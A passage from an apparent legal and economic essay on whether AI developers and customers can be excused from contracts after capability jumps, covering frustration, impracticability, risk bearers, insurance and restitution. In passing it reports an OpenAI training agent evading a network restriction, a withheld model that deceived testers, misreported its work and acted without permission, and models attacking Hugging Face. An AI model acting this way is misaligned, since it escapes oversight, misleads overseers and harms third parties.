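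A developer that published no thresholds would be only slightly safer in court. The court would ask what a reasonable party in the industry could have foreseen, and by 2026 several developers had published thresholds of this kind.

### Events a party brings on itself

Even a complete surprise does not excuse a party that caused it. The standard English authority is *Maritime National Fish v. Ocean Trawlers* (1935), which the Privy Council decided on appeal from Canada. Maritime had chartered a trawler, the *St. Cuthbert*, that could fish only with an otter trawl, a type of net that required a government licence. The company ran five trawlers but could license only three. It chose three others, then argued that the lack of a licence had frustrated the charter of the *St. Cuthbert*. The Privy Council held that the company still owed the hire because its own choice had left the trawler without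 a licence.

Maritime would also have had difficulty with foreseeability. The licensing law dated from 1929, and the company renewed the charter in July 1932 at a lower rate of hire, according to the headnote to the Privy Council's *Ocean Trawlers, Ltd. v. Maritime National Fish, Ltd* (1935).

English courts apply the rule even if the original event was an accident. In the Court of Appeal's *J. Lauritzen A.S. v. Wijsmuller B.V. (The “Super Servant Two”)* (1990), Wijsmuller had agreed to carry a drilling rig on either *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. *Super Servant Two* sank before the job began, and Wijsmuller had already allocated *Super Servant One* to other customers. The court held that the sinking did not frustrate the contract, because Wijsmuller could have used *Super Servant One* and chose not to. Lord Justice Bingham described a frustrating event as one over which the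 parties have no control. Wijsmuller had also spent two weeks reviewing its options, whereas frustration ends a contract automatically.

This is hard on a supplier that has lost part of its capacity through no fault of its own and cannot supply all its customers. A journal note on the trial court's decision, *Self-Induced Frustration and Force Majeure Clauses*, points out that such a supplier is likely to breach some customers' contracts whatever it does, unless it has a suitable clause. The American rule on dividing a short supply is more lenient, so the choice of governing law could matter a great deal if courts extend that rule to AI services.

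### When the developer trained the model

A developer that trains a model with dangerous abilities has a weak claim that the jump was beyond its control. It chose the training data, how much compute to use and when to run the training. It could have trained a smaller model or stopped at an earlier checkpoint. An English court would probably regard the consequences for the developer's other contracts as self-induced.

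The developer could reply that it controlled the training run but not the result. Nobody can specify in advance exactly which abilities a model will acquire, whereas Wijsmuller's choice of ship was far more straightforward. This reply is stronger in the United States, where excuse depends on whether the party was at fault, because training a better model is lawful and is what customers pay for. It would fail if the developer had ignored warning signs. Even without fault, an American court could hold that a company whose business is making models more capable bears the risk of a capability jump.

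The other side has an easier case if the developer was careless after training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction on 20 September 2026 and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. If that halt had delayed work OpenAI owed to a customer, the customer could compare OpenAI with the charterers of *The Eugenia*, who could not rely on the ship being trapped as an excuse because they had sent it into a danger zone in breach of their contract.

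However, Lord Denning then considered the canal's closure separately, because it would have happened wherever the ship was. Similarly, a developer at fault for one event could still rely on an independent one. If its own agent escaped in the same week that a new law banned the service it had promised to supply, the ban might excuse it even though the escape would not.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the choice to withhold

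On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and had sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and reporting what it had done.

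This was only partly a capability jump. The model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but also more likely to carry on without asking permission or to use outside tools when that was unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model.

Suppose OpenAI had promised a software company access to GPT-6.1 Astra by 31 October, with no clause about safety. The model existed and OpenAI could have supplied it, but decided not to. An English court would probably treat this as a choice like Maritime's decision to license its other trawlers. The comparison is a little unfair, because Maritime acted for its own commercial benefit, whereas OpenAI was protecting users. But Lord Justice Bingham's test depends on control over the event, and a company still controls a decision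 it makes for a good reason.

American law is more favorable to OpenAI, since a risk of injury can make performance impracticable. In the opera case, the concert hall might have found enough emergency power to light the stage by ten or eleven o'clock, but the Fourth Circuit still took seriously the danger of keeping 6,500 people in a dark park during a storm. However, the concert hall had not caused the storm, and the Park Service had pressed for cancellation. OpenAI created the hazard in GPT-6.1 Astra, set the standard and judged the result. A court would want strong evidence from the tests, and preferably from an outside evaluator, before it excused OpenAI based on the company's own assessment.

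OpenAI could also argue that the law required it to withhold the model, because California's SB 53 obliges a developer to follow its own safety framework. This argument would help only if the framework forbade the release, and Jain spoke of a bar for safety and alignment without citing a legal duty. Even then, the framework would be a weaker excuse than a government order, because the customer could answer that OpenAI wrote it and had the power to amend it.

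### When the model is someone else's

A customer or a rival laboratory can satisfy the second limit much more easily, because it did not train the model and could not have stopped its release. It still has to overcome the foreseeability limit and prove that the burden is extreme.

Suppose a software company promised in 2025 to fix every serious flaw in its product within 30 days for a fixed annual fee, and in 2026 other people's models started finding flaws much faster. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations' counts of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. If the company's workload rose in the same way, it would have 3.6 times as many flaws to fix. The company did not cause the increase, but it would probably still lose on foreseeability and severity. It had promised to fix flaws because people would keep finding them, and courts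 have refused to excuse doublings in cost.

Under a rule based only on who made the choice, the result might be different if the company had found the extra flaws itself. Many of the organisations in Epoch AI's count were using Mythos Preview to search their own code, so a customer could argue that such a company had created its own extra work. Accepting that argument would be a mistake, because the flaws were already there and attackers might have found them first.

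### Does the rule punish caution?

A developer can keep its contract by releasing a doubtful model on time, but may have to pay damages if it holds the model back. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 on its own judgment a day before the government's order, its excuse would have been much weaker. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of its plans voluntarily, so OpenAI had no order to rely on. A cautious developer might be tempted to ask for an order, but American sales law denies the excuse to a seller that colluded in getting one.

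Johnston recounts that during the pandemic, the legal scholars Hoffman and Hwang argued that courts should excuse performance that might spread disease, and more generally should refuse to enforce contracts as written when performance would harm third parties. A developer could make the same argument for not releasing a dangerous model, but courts did not adopt it during the pandemic. Johnston found that when they did excuse a party, it was nearly always because a clause in the contract allowed it.

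One reply to the objection is that the developer can ask for such a clause. Johnston argues that a narrow excuse makes a party pay for the right not to perform, and that the other side learns from the bargaining how much it can safely invest in the deal. If OpenAI wants to be free to cancel a release on safety grounds, it can say so in the contract and perhaps accept a lower price. The customer then knows not to plan a product launch around the October date. *The Construction of Force Majeure Clauses and Self-Induced Frustration*, a journal note on *The Super Servant Two*, likewise stresses the practical advantages of a well-drafted clause. Negotiating a clause works well between companies with lawyers, but it does little for a developer that has already signed hundreds of contracts without one.

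Another reply is that a developer that could escape its delivery promises whenever its own model proved unsafe would have less reason to test early or promise cautiously. It might also invoke safety when the real problem was cost, which a court would find hard to detect because the developer holds most of the evidence.

The rule also doesn't force anyone to release a dangerous model, because the developer can hold the model back and pay damages. But the developer compares only its own costs. It would pay the damages for withholding, while strangers would bear much of the harm from a release, as Hugging Face did in July. The contract rule therefore pushes the developer towards release unless it also expects to pay for that harm through lawsuits or regulatory penalties.

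The strength of this pressure depends on the size of the damages. A customer that expected GPT-6.1 Astra and kept GPT-6 Astra has lost the difference in value between two fairly similar models, and many software contracts cap what it could recover. The pressure would be much greater on a developer that had promised one very large customer exclusive use of a new model by a fixed date and had no right to supply an older one instead.

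## Who should bear the loss: economic and moral theories

Judges decide most excuse cases by asking what the parties assumed, what they could foresee and who caused the event. Many economists would instead ask who could have dealt with the risk most cheaply. Other scholars think it is fair for the parties to share a loss when nobody allocated it and nobody is to blame for it. Courts have almost no decisions on capability jumps to follow, so these theories may influence how they rule. Negotiators can also use the theories to argue for putting the risk on one side or the other.

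### The superior risk bearer

Posner and Rosenfield (1977) give the best-known economic account in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*. They assume that companies use contracts partly to divide up risks, but that writing a term for every possible event would cost more than it is worth. They argue that when a contract doesn't cover an event, a court should supply the term the parties would have agreed to if they had discussed it. Both parties would have wanted the term that minimized the total cost of the deal, including the cost of bearing risk, because they could divide the saving through the price.

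Under Posner and Rosenfield's theory, if one party could have prevented the event for less than the loss it was likely to cause, that party should bear the loss. If neither could, the loss should fall on the cheaper insurer. They use "insurer" broadly. A company is a good insurer if it can estimate the event's likelihood and the damage it would do, and can either buy a policy or absorb the loss across a large and varied business. A court should excuse the promisor only if the other party is the superior risk bearer, meaning the one that can prevent, estimate or insure against the risk at lower cost. The same test covers every excuse doctrine. *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* notes that Posner and Rosenfield thought impracticability serves the same purpose as impossibility and frustration.

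Judge Posner gave a farming example in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co* (1986). A grower agrees to sell his crop to a grain elevator, a business that stores and trades grain. If blight destroys the crop, courts usually excuse the grower. He had every reason to prevent the blight, so he probably couldn't have. The elevator can bear the loss more easily because it buys from many growers, and blight will not hit them all in one season. Posner explained *Krell v Henry*, the case of the flat overlooking the coronation route, in a similar way, because Krell could let the rooms again at the same high price for the new coronation date.

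The test sometimes counts against the promisor. Wirtz recounts *Stees v. Leonard* (1874), in which a Minnesota builder put up three storeys on quicksand. They collapsed, and collapsed again after he rebuilt them. The court held him to his promise, reasoning that he should have qualified it. An economist would reach the same result because a builder can usually test the soil more cheaply than a client can.

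### Developers, customers, suppliers and governments

A developer usually has the most control over a jump in its own model, since it decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it. It also sees the test results first. However, it may know very little about what a failure would cost a particular bank or hospital. A developer with thousands of customers can cover occasional losses by charging each customer slightly more, as long as the losses don't all arrive together. It can't prevent a jump in a competitor's model, but it is probably still better than its customers at estimating the danger, and it can often improve the safeguards for all of them at once.

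A business customer can't stop a capability jump, but it can limit how much its work depends on one model by keeping a second supplier, restricting which systems the model can reach, or retaining staff who can do the work without it. It also knows better than the developer what an outage would cost. Under the economic theory, the customer should therefore bear at least the part of a loss that it could have avoided cheaply.

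A company that rents out chips and data centres might be a good risk bearer when a single developer pauses a training run, even though it has no say in what the model learns. Like Krell, it can rent the space to someone else, as long as other developers are short of computing power. If a regulator suspends training across the industry, there may be no other tenant. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon requires payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. Under Posner and Rosenfield's theory, a court should enforce a term like that even if Amazon could bear the risk at lower cost.

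Governments can forbid a release, test several companies' models and spread a loss across all taxpayers, which no company can do. A government that promised to pay for losses, though, would give developers and customers less reason to avoid them. Governments can also cause losses. The US government could have prevented some of the disruption from the Fable 5 shutdown by issuing a narrower order. But it was not a party to Anthropic's contracts with its customers, so a court deciding a dispute over one of those contracts could not simply have made the government pay.

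### A worked example

Suppose a capability jump has a 10% chance of causing a customer a $20 million loss during a contract. For $0.5 million, the vendor can test more thoroughly and cut the chance to 4%. For $0.3 million, the customer can set up a backup system and cut the loss to $12 million. The total expected cost depends on who acts:

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total |
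|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% × $20m = $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Vendor only | $0.5m | 4% × $20m = $0.8m | $1.3m |
| Customer only | $0.3m | 10% × $12m = $1.2m | $1.5m |
| Both | $0.8m | 4% × $12m = $0.48m | $1.28m |

If the vendor has to compensate the customer in full, it will pay for the testing, because spending $0.5 million cuts its expected bill by $1.2 million. The customer has no financial reason to set up a backup, because it will get its money back either way. The total is then $1.3 million. If a court would excuse the vendor instead, the customer sets up the backup, the vendor skips the testing, and the total is $1.5 million. A court that had to put the whole loss on one side should choose the vendor, but neither rule gets the total down to $1.28 million.

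Splitting the loss equally doesn't achieve this either, because only one of the two sides will act. If the vendor tests, the backup saves the customer only $0.16 million on its half of the expected loss, less than the $0.3 million it costs. If the customer has a backup, testing saves the vendor only $0.36 million on its half, less than the $0.5 million it costs.

A fixed payment works better. Suppose the vendor must pay $12 million if the event happens, whatever the customer loses. Testing reduces the vendor's expected payment by $0.72 million, so the vendor tests. Because the customer bears any loss above $12 million, a backup that costs $0.3 million saves the customer an expected $0.32 million, so the customer sets one up. Ordinary contract law has a similar aim when it denies compensation for losses that the claimant could reasonably have avoided, mostly after the breach. But a court has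 to know which precautions were reasonable.

The example also leaves out the cost of insurance. Insurers charge more than the expected loss to cover their expenses and profit, and this extra charge is called the loading. Franzoni (2026) finds that in accident law, when people can buy insurance on these terms, the efficient level of care depends on the cost of precautions, the expected reduction in harm and the loading. People's incomes and attitudes to risk no longer matter. If the loading in the example is 50%, the total is $1.7 million when only the vendor acts and $1.52 million when both do. The customer's backup is then worth a net $180,000 instead of $20,000.

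### Can courts apply the test?

In the example, the backup costs $0.3 million and saves $8 million if the event happens, so it is worth buying only if the chance of the event is above 3.75%. If the vendor's testing cut the chance to 3.5% instead of 4%, the customer would do better without the backup. Few forecasts of AI capabilities are that precise, and a judge would make the estimate years later, knowing that the event had happened.

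Alan Sykes raised a more general version of this problem in *The Doctrine of Commercial Impracticability in a Second-Best World* (1990). He found that excusing the promisor can improve on ordinary damages, but only in limited circumstances that courts will often lack the information to recognise. Johnston notes that one scholar listed eight factors a court might have to weigh just to identify the superior risk bearer.

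A vague test also causes disputes, because each side can read it in its own favour. *When should contract damages be relieved under changed circumstances?* (2024) treats the choice of test as a trade-off between allocating the risk well and avoiding the cost of those disputes. The best test depends partly on how the parties resolve disputes and whether they rely on informal norms. A developer and a cloud supplier that expect to work together for ten years might manage with a loose standard that would work badly between strangers.

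George Triantis objected to the premise that courts must fill a gap when an event was unknown. In *Contractual Allocations of Unknown Risks* (1992), he argued that parties can allocate a risk they can't imagine by allocating a broader one that includes it. Suppose a developer promises safeguards at a fixed price for three years. Even if neither side thought of the particular attack that a new model makes possible, the fixed price assigns the developer the broader risk that protection will become more expensive for any reason. On this view, the developer has already been paid to bear the risk.

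Triantis's argument is a good one when the contract states a fixed price or a required level of protection. But a broad term doesn't always show that anyone chose to cover an extreme event. A developer that priced in a doubling of its costs may have had no basis for pricing in a fiftyfold increase, and the customer might have refused to pay for it. The argument also works better for experienced companies than for a school that clicked to accept standard terms.

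Andrew Kull questioned whether courts should move these losses at all. According to Wirtz, Kull argued that once American courts excuse a party, they generally neither return the other side's money nor compensate it for what it has spent, so the loss stays where it fell. In *Mistake, Frustration, and the Windfall Principle of Contract Remedies* (1991), Kull presents this as a choice between the benefits of freedom of contract and the advantages of letting courts improve on private bargains, with fairness as the main justification for intervention. If courts predictably leave losses alone, the parties can control their exposure through the payment schedule. A customer that pays $2 million upfront for a year's access to a model has much more to lose from a shutdown in the second month than one that pays monthly. But companies often choose payment dates to manage cash flow, without thinking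 about who would bear the cost of a shutdown.

Johnston prefers a simple default rule that courts do not excuse parties from performing. He argues that contracts are valuable largely because they protect both sides from changes in the market, which makes both more willing to invest in the deal. The more often courts excuse parties because of events that move with the market, the less a contract differs from waiting to buy at the future price. This argument applies to capability jumps, which can make older models cheaper and adequate safeguards more expensive at the same time. A buyer that wanted protection from those changes would get little from a contract that ended when they occurred.

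### Do courts and companies use it?

Johnston writes that no judicial opinion has applied Posner and Rosenfield's test, and Wirtz says their article has not been influential. Posner's own 1986 opinion in a case about NIPSCO, an Indiana electricity company, comes closest to applying the test. In 1978 NIPSCO had agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years. The price started at $24 a ton and had reached $44 by 1985. Under the contract it could rise but not fall below a floor. By then NIPSCO could buy electricity from other companies for less than it cost to generate its own from this coal, and the state regulator would not let it charge its customers for the difference. NIPSCO stopped taking the coal and asked the court to excuse it from the contract. A jury awarded the mine's owners $181 million.

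Posner described the excuse doctrines as ways of shifting risk to the party better able to bear it, but he did not compare the two companies' abilities to prevent or insure against the loss because the contract had already allocated the risk. A buyer that agrees to a fixed quantity and a minimum price takes the risk that prices will fall, so the doctrines had "no place" in the case. The opinion supports the theory in principle but also shows that a court seldom needs it when the contract has a clear price term.

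Companies don't seem to favor the superior risk bearer test either. Bayern (2019), in *The Impossibility of Simple Models of Impossibility in Contract Law*, reviewed Uri Benoliel's study of almost 2,000 commercial contracts. Most of them left the traditional impossibility rule in place. None of the contracts that changed it explicitly assigned the risk to the superior risk bearer, and few seemed consistent with that approach. This is evidence against the theory that sophisticated parties would have agreed to the test, but it isn't conclusive, because a company can assign a particular risk to the superior risk bearer through its price or warranties without using the term.

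### The Westinghouse uranium contracts

In *Commercial Impossibility, the Uranium Market and the Westinghouse Case* (1977), the economist Paul Joskow tested the economic approach on a real dispute. To help sell its nuclear reactors, Westinghouse had promised electricity companies uranium at fixed prices. In September 1975 it announced that it would not deliver about 70 million pounds of that uranium. The contract prices averaged around $10 a pound. The market price rose from about $7 at the start of 1974 to about $40 by mid-1976, so Westinghouse faced a loss of around $2 billion.

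Westinghouse pleaded impracticability under section 2-615 of the UCC, the American rule for sellers of goods, blaming events such as the 1973 oil embargo and the rise in energy prices that followed. Joskow examined the uranium market and concluded that the plea was weak. Westinghouse had promised far more uranium than it owned or had arranged to buy, in effect betting that the price would not rise much. It could have bought uranium in advance or signed contracts with mines. It also knew the total amount it had promised its customers, which no single electricity company knew. In 1978 a federal judge in Virginia refused to excuse Westinghouse, and most of the cases ended in settlements.

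The insurance test alone would have made this a closer case, because electricity companies can sometimes pass fuel costs on to millions of households and so might have spread the loss more widely than Westinghouse could. But Westinghouse had created its own exposure and could have reduced it, and both facts counted against it.

A developer could make a similar bet by selling three years of guaranteed protection without reserving the computing power to provide it. If monitoring later needs much more computing power and chip prices rise, the developer would be in Westinghouse's position. The comparison fails if a future model requires safeguards that nobody has invented yet, because the developer can't buy them in advance the way Westinghouse could have bought more uranium in 1973.

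### Fairness when nobody allocated the loss

In *Contract as Promise* (1981), the philosopher and lawyer Charles Fried argued that a promise binds people because they chose to make it. When an event falls outside what they agreed, there is no choice of theirs for a court to enforce, so Fried thought courts should turn to other principles. One was that the parties should share the loss because they had joined in a common project. It applied if nobody was at fault and neither side had given the other a benefit it could fairly reclaim. Jeffrey Harrison's *A Case for Loss Sharing* (1983) also argued for dividing such losses instead of putting them all on one side.

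Under Melvin Eisenberg's test, as Johnston describes it, a court should excuse a promisor if an assumption that both sides tacitly shared turns out to be false, whether or not they had a common project. One such assumption is that the promisor won't bear a loss much greater than the parties would reasonably have expected it to bear. Suppose a developer and a hospital group both understood that protecting the hospitals' AI service might cost up to $2 million more than planned, and a capability jump raises the extra cost to $15 million. A court applying Eisenberg's test would have good grounds to excuse the developer, even if the developer was the better insurer. Johnston objects that the court would have to reconstruct an unwritten understanding about the range of losses, and the parties may never have had one.

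Economists also reply that the customer pays for this kind of fairness in advance. The hospital group will offer less for the contract if courts will make it share unexpected costs, and the developer will charge more if they won't. This argument is persuasive when both sides knew about the risk and could price it. If neither side foresaw the risk, the price could not have reflected it, and a court would be dividing a loss that nobody had been paid to bear.

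Fairness also depends on who would have kept the gains, as the court said of the tenant in *Paradine v Jane*. Posner applied the same idea to NIPSCO. If the regulator would have made the company pass on the gains from a good coal contract to its customers, it should have let the company pass on some of the losses from a bad one, provided the contract was prudent when NIPSCO signed it. A developer whose new model doubles its revenue would struggle to persuade anyone that its customers should share the cost of making that model safe. A small security firm that promised to defend a client, and then faced attackers using somebody else's model, would get much more sympathy.

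On fairness, Wirtz also asks why courts ignore the other side's losses when they decide whether to excuse a party. Suppose continuing to protect a hospital would cost a developer $15 million, and stopping would cost the hospital $40 million. Someone concerned with fairness might let the developer recover part of its extra cost, but would struggle to justify releasing it from the duty altogether.

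### Losses to people outside the contract

Posner and Rosenfield's method minimises the two parties' costs. If other people also suffer losses, the cheapest arrangement for the parties can still involve too little care.

Suppose the event in the worked example would also cause $100 million of harm to strangers, and neither party would have to pay for it. The vendor could spend another $2 million on stronger isolation and cut the chance of the event from 4% to 1%. If the customer has its backup, the stronger isolation saves the two parties an expected $0.36 million, so neither wants to pay for it. Counting the strangers' losses, it saves $3.36 million, which is more than it costs. A contract clause that only moves losses between the two parties would not change their calculation. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was in the strangers' position.

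Product liability law can make a developer take such losses into account. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Astra went on sale in September, so claims about that version would generally fall under older rules, which are less clear about software. Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't limit this liability by contract, and its liability isn't reduced if someone else, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm.

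Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for property they use only for work or data they use professionally. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

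It also lets manufacturers plead the development-risk defence, under which they escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a developer can't rely on the limits of its own testing. If an outside researcher had already published a method that would have exposed a dangerous ability, the defence would probably fail.

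Timing matters as much here as it does for frustration and mistake. A court can look at the state of knowledge when the product went on the market and during any later period when the manufacturer controlled it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and can update it at any time probably keeps that control. If researchers discover in July that a model released in March can be turned against its users, the developer may have a defence for harm in April but not for harm in September. A developer that sold a copy of the weights and can no longer change them would have a better argument that only the state of knowledge in March counts.

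Member states may keep existing rules that deny the defence, and may deny it for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest. Under the previous directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all. Supporters of the defence argue that companies would develop fewer new products, and struggle to insure them, if they had to pay for dangers that nobody could have discovered. On insurance, the superior risk bearer theory favours making the manufacturer liable, because an injured individual is usually much worse at estimating or spreading the loss. The theory gives less guidance on prevention, because a company can't guard against a defect that nobody can discover. But liability for such defects would give the company a reason to fund research into better tests.

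### Why insurers exclude AI

An insurer relies on most of its customers having no claim in any given year. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay out $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, the chance that it will have to pay more than $20 million is well under 1%. If instead all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and a single flaw would hit them all, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance of having to pay $1 billion. Each additional company that uses the same model adds $1 million to that possible payout. Posner's grain elevator could bear the risk of blight because it bought from many growers, who were unlikely to all lose their crops at once, but an insurer whose customers all use the same model doesn't have that protection.

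In November 2025 an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that had deployed AI, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to a thousand or ten thousand losses at once. The newspaper reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions.

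Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 that insurers can add to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims from other people. The broadest version excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It applies to claims arising from any person's use of AI, so a company could lose cover after an attack involving somebody else's model even if it had never used AI.

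Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays if an AI system performs substantially worse than it did at the outset. That could suit a customer whose safeguards weaken as attackers get better models, if the policy counts worse results against stronger attackers as a drop in the system's performance. A court applying the economic theory would need to check what cover was available when the parties signed, because it would be wrong to call a customer the cheaper insurer if every policy it could buy excluded AI.

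Insurance cover can disappear quickly, as it did for pollution in the 1980s. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* reports that at least a dozen insurers had been offering pollution cover and more than 40 had joined a pool to spread the risk further. By the end of 1984, London reinsurers had pulled out. About eight insurers remained worldwide, and only two covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. By the summer of 1986, only one insurer still covered gradual pollution. If a ten-year AI contract assigns a risk to one side because that side can insure it, the insurance may become unavailable before the contract ends.

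### Catastrophes too large to insure

Liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer worth $5 billion faces a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected loss is $5 million. It would refuse to spend $20 million to remove the risk, even though the benefit to society would be five times the cost. A larger developer would have more to lose, but no company could pay for the worst outcomes that AI developers warn about.

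In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for this risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm through a failure that could have caused an uninsurable one, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. After an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, the court would ask how likely the same containment failure had been to cause something far worse.

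That estimate would be very hard to make. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Posner's later book on catastrophic risks, noted that economists depend on risk analysts, who sometimes can't estimate the size of a threat. Weil's proposal would still do some good if courts could make only a rough estimate, since most of this risk currently carries no charge. But two courts could easily reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and a developer could not plan around that.

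Governments have sometimes created special schemes to cover large losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress decides how to cover any costs beyond that. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safeguards, because it would help pay for their accidents. It would be harder to set up, since a regulator would have to decide which AI companies are dangerous enough to belong, which is harder than counting reactors. A developer that had published its model's weights might also be unable to prevent the accidents it was paying for.

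## Ending the contract or adjusting it: what follows a successful plea

When a party proves an excuse, a common-law court normally discharges the contract. Both sides are free of their remaining duties, and neither owes damages for stopping. A short interruption only suspends the duty, but otherwise the contract either ends or continues unchanged. An English court has no general power to continue a frustrated contract on new terms. American courts have occasionally done so, and the civil codes of Germany, France and China expressly allow it. For a safety commitment, the choice between ending the contract and adjusting it may matter more than whether the plea succeeds, because discharge ends the protection as well as the expense of providing it.

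### Money already paid or spent

English courts at first left payments as they stood when the contract ended. In *Chandler v Webster* (1904), another coronation case, a man had agreed to pay £141 15s in advance for a room overlooking the procession, and had paid £100. The Court of Appeal let the owner keep the £100 and collect the rest, because the whole sum had fallen due before the procession was cancelled. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in 1942. But under the new rule, a buyer could recover its money only if it had received nothing in return, and the seller could not deduct its expenses.

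Parliament changed both points in the *Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943*. Suppose a bank orders a customised AI model for £1.2 million and pays £800,000 on signing. The developer spends £500,000 on the work, and then a new law bans such models. Under section 1(2) the bank gets its £800,000 back and owes nothing more, but the court may let the developer keep up to £500,000 for its expenses if that is just. The developer cannot keep more than the bank had paid or owed before the ban. If the whole price was due on delivery, the developer gets nothing under this rule.

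Section 1(3) covers benefits other than money. If the developer had delivered a security review that the bank can still use, the court may order the bank to pay a just sum, up to the review's value to the bank. The court must consider how the frustrating event affected that value, so a review useful only for the banned model might earn the developer very little. The court generally ignores insurance payouts unless the contract or a statute required the insurance. Section 3 of the *Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943* gives an arbitrator the same powers.

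The 1943 Act gives judges a lot of discretion over repayment. In *Gamerco v ICM/Fair Warning* (1995), a promoter had paid $412,500 towards a Guns N' Roses concert in Madrid before the authorities closed the stadium as unsafe. The band's side had spent about $50,000, but the judge ordered it to return the full payment because the promoter had also lost heavily. A book chapter with the same title as the Act, *Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943* (2023), argues for repeal and defends the position the courts had reached just before the Act. It argues that the Act confuses unwinding a whole contract with returning a payment whose condition has failed.

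In the United States, section 377 of the Restatement entitles a discharged party to restitution, the return of any benefit it has given the other side. Because restitution depends on what the other side received, the developer in the example would have to return the £800,000 and could claim nothing for work it had not delivered. Section 272(2) also lets a court grant relief "on such terms as justice requires", including compensation for spending in reliance on the contract, but according to Wirtz, parties rarely invoke it. Kull's finding that American courts tend to leave losses where they fall is another reason not to count on a refund.

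The 18 days without Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would probably have led to small claims. Suppose an American customer had paid $730,000 in advance for a year of that model alone, or $2,000 a day. If an excuse covered the whole period, the customer would have a good case for a refund of $36,000, because an excuse does not entitle the supplier to payment for a service it hasn't provided. An excuse does protect the supplier from damages, so the customer could not claim for business it lost in those weeks. If the fee also covered Anthropic's other models, which kept running, the refund would be smaller. In England the 1943 Act would probably not apply, since losing 18 days of a year is unlikely to frustrate the contract, and the customer would depend on its contract's terms about outages.

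### The aluminium contract

The best-known American decision to adjust a contract instead of ending it is the U.S. District Court's *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc* (1980). In 1967 Aluminum Company of America (ALCOA) agreed to turn alumina, the raw material for aluminium, into metal for Essex, which made wire and cable. The contract ran to the end of 1983, and Essex could extend it to 1988. Open Casebook's *Non Performance without Breach*, which reprints the opinion, sets out the starting price of 15 cents a pound:

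| Part of the price | Starting amount | Changed in line with |
|---|---|---|
| Demand charge | 5 cents | An index of construction costs |
| Fixed production charge | 4 cents | Nothing |
| Non-labour production costs | 3 cents | The Wholesale Price Index for industrial commodities |
| Labour costs | 3 cents | ALCOA's hourly labour costs at the plant |

The total could not exceed 65% of a published market price for aluminium. ALCOA had hired the economist Alan Greenspan to help design the formula, and both companies had checked the indices' past behaviour. ALCOA hoped to earn about 4 cents a pound and could foresee earning between 1 and 7 cents.

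After 1973, oil prices and pollution controls drove up the cost of electricity, the main non-labour cost of making aluminium. By 1978 the wholesale index had roughly doubled since 1967, which raised the 3-cent part of the price to about 6.3 cents, but ALCOA's actual non-labour costs had risen almost sixfold, to 22.7 cents. ALCOA lost 10.5 cents on every pound that year, or $8.6 million. Essex was reselling some of the metal for 73 cents a pound after buying it for about 36. At the time of the trial, ALCOA still had a net profit of $9 million on the contract, but it expected to lose more than $75 million over the remaining term. The judge put the loss over the contract's whole life at more than $60 million.

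Judge Teitelbaum accepted ALCOA's pleas of mistake, impracticability and frustration. On mistake, Essex argued that ALCOA had merely made a bad prediction. The judge decided that the companies had been wrong about an existing fact, the index's ability to track ALCOA's costs, even though nobody could have known it in 1967. Essex also argued that ALCOA had accepted the risk by agreeing to a maximum price without asking for a minimum. The judge answered that the companies had accepted uncertainty only within a range, and that both would have thought a result far outside it highly unlikely.

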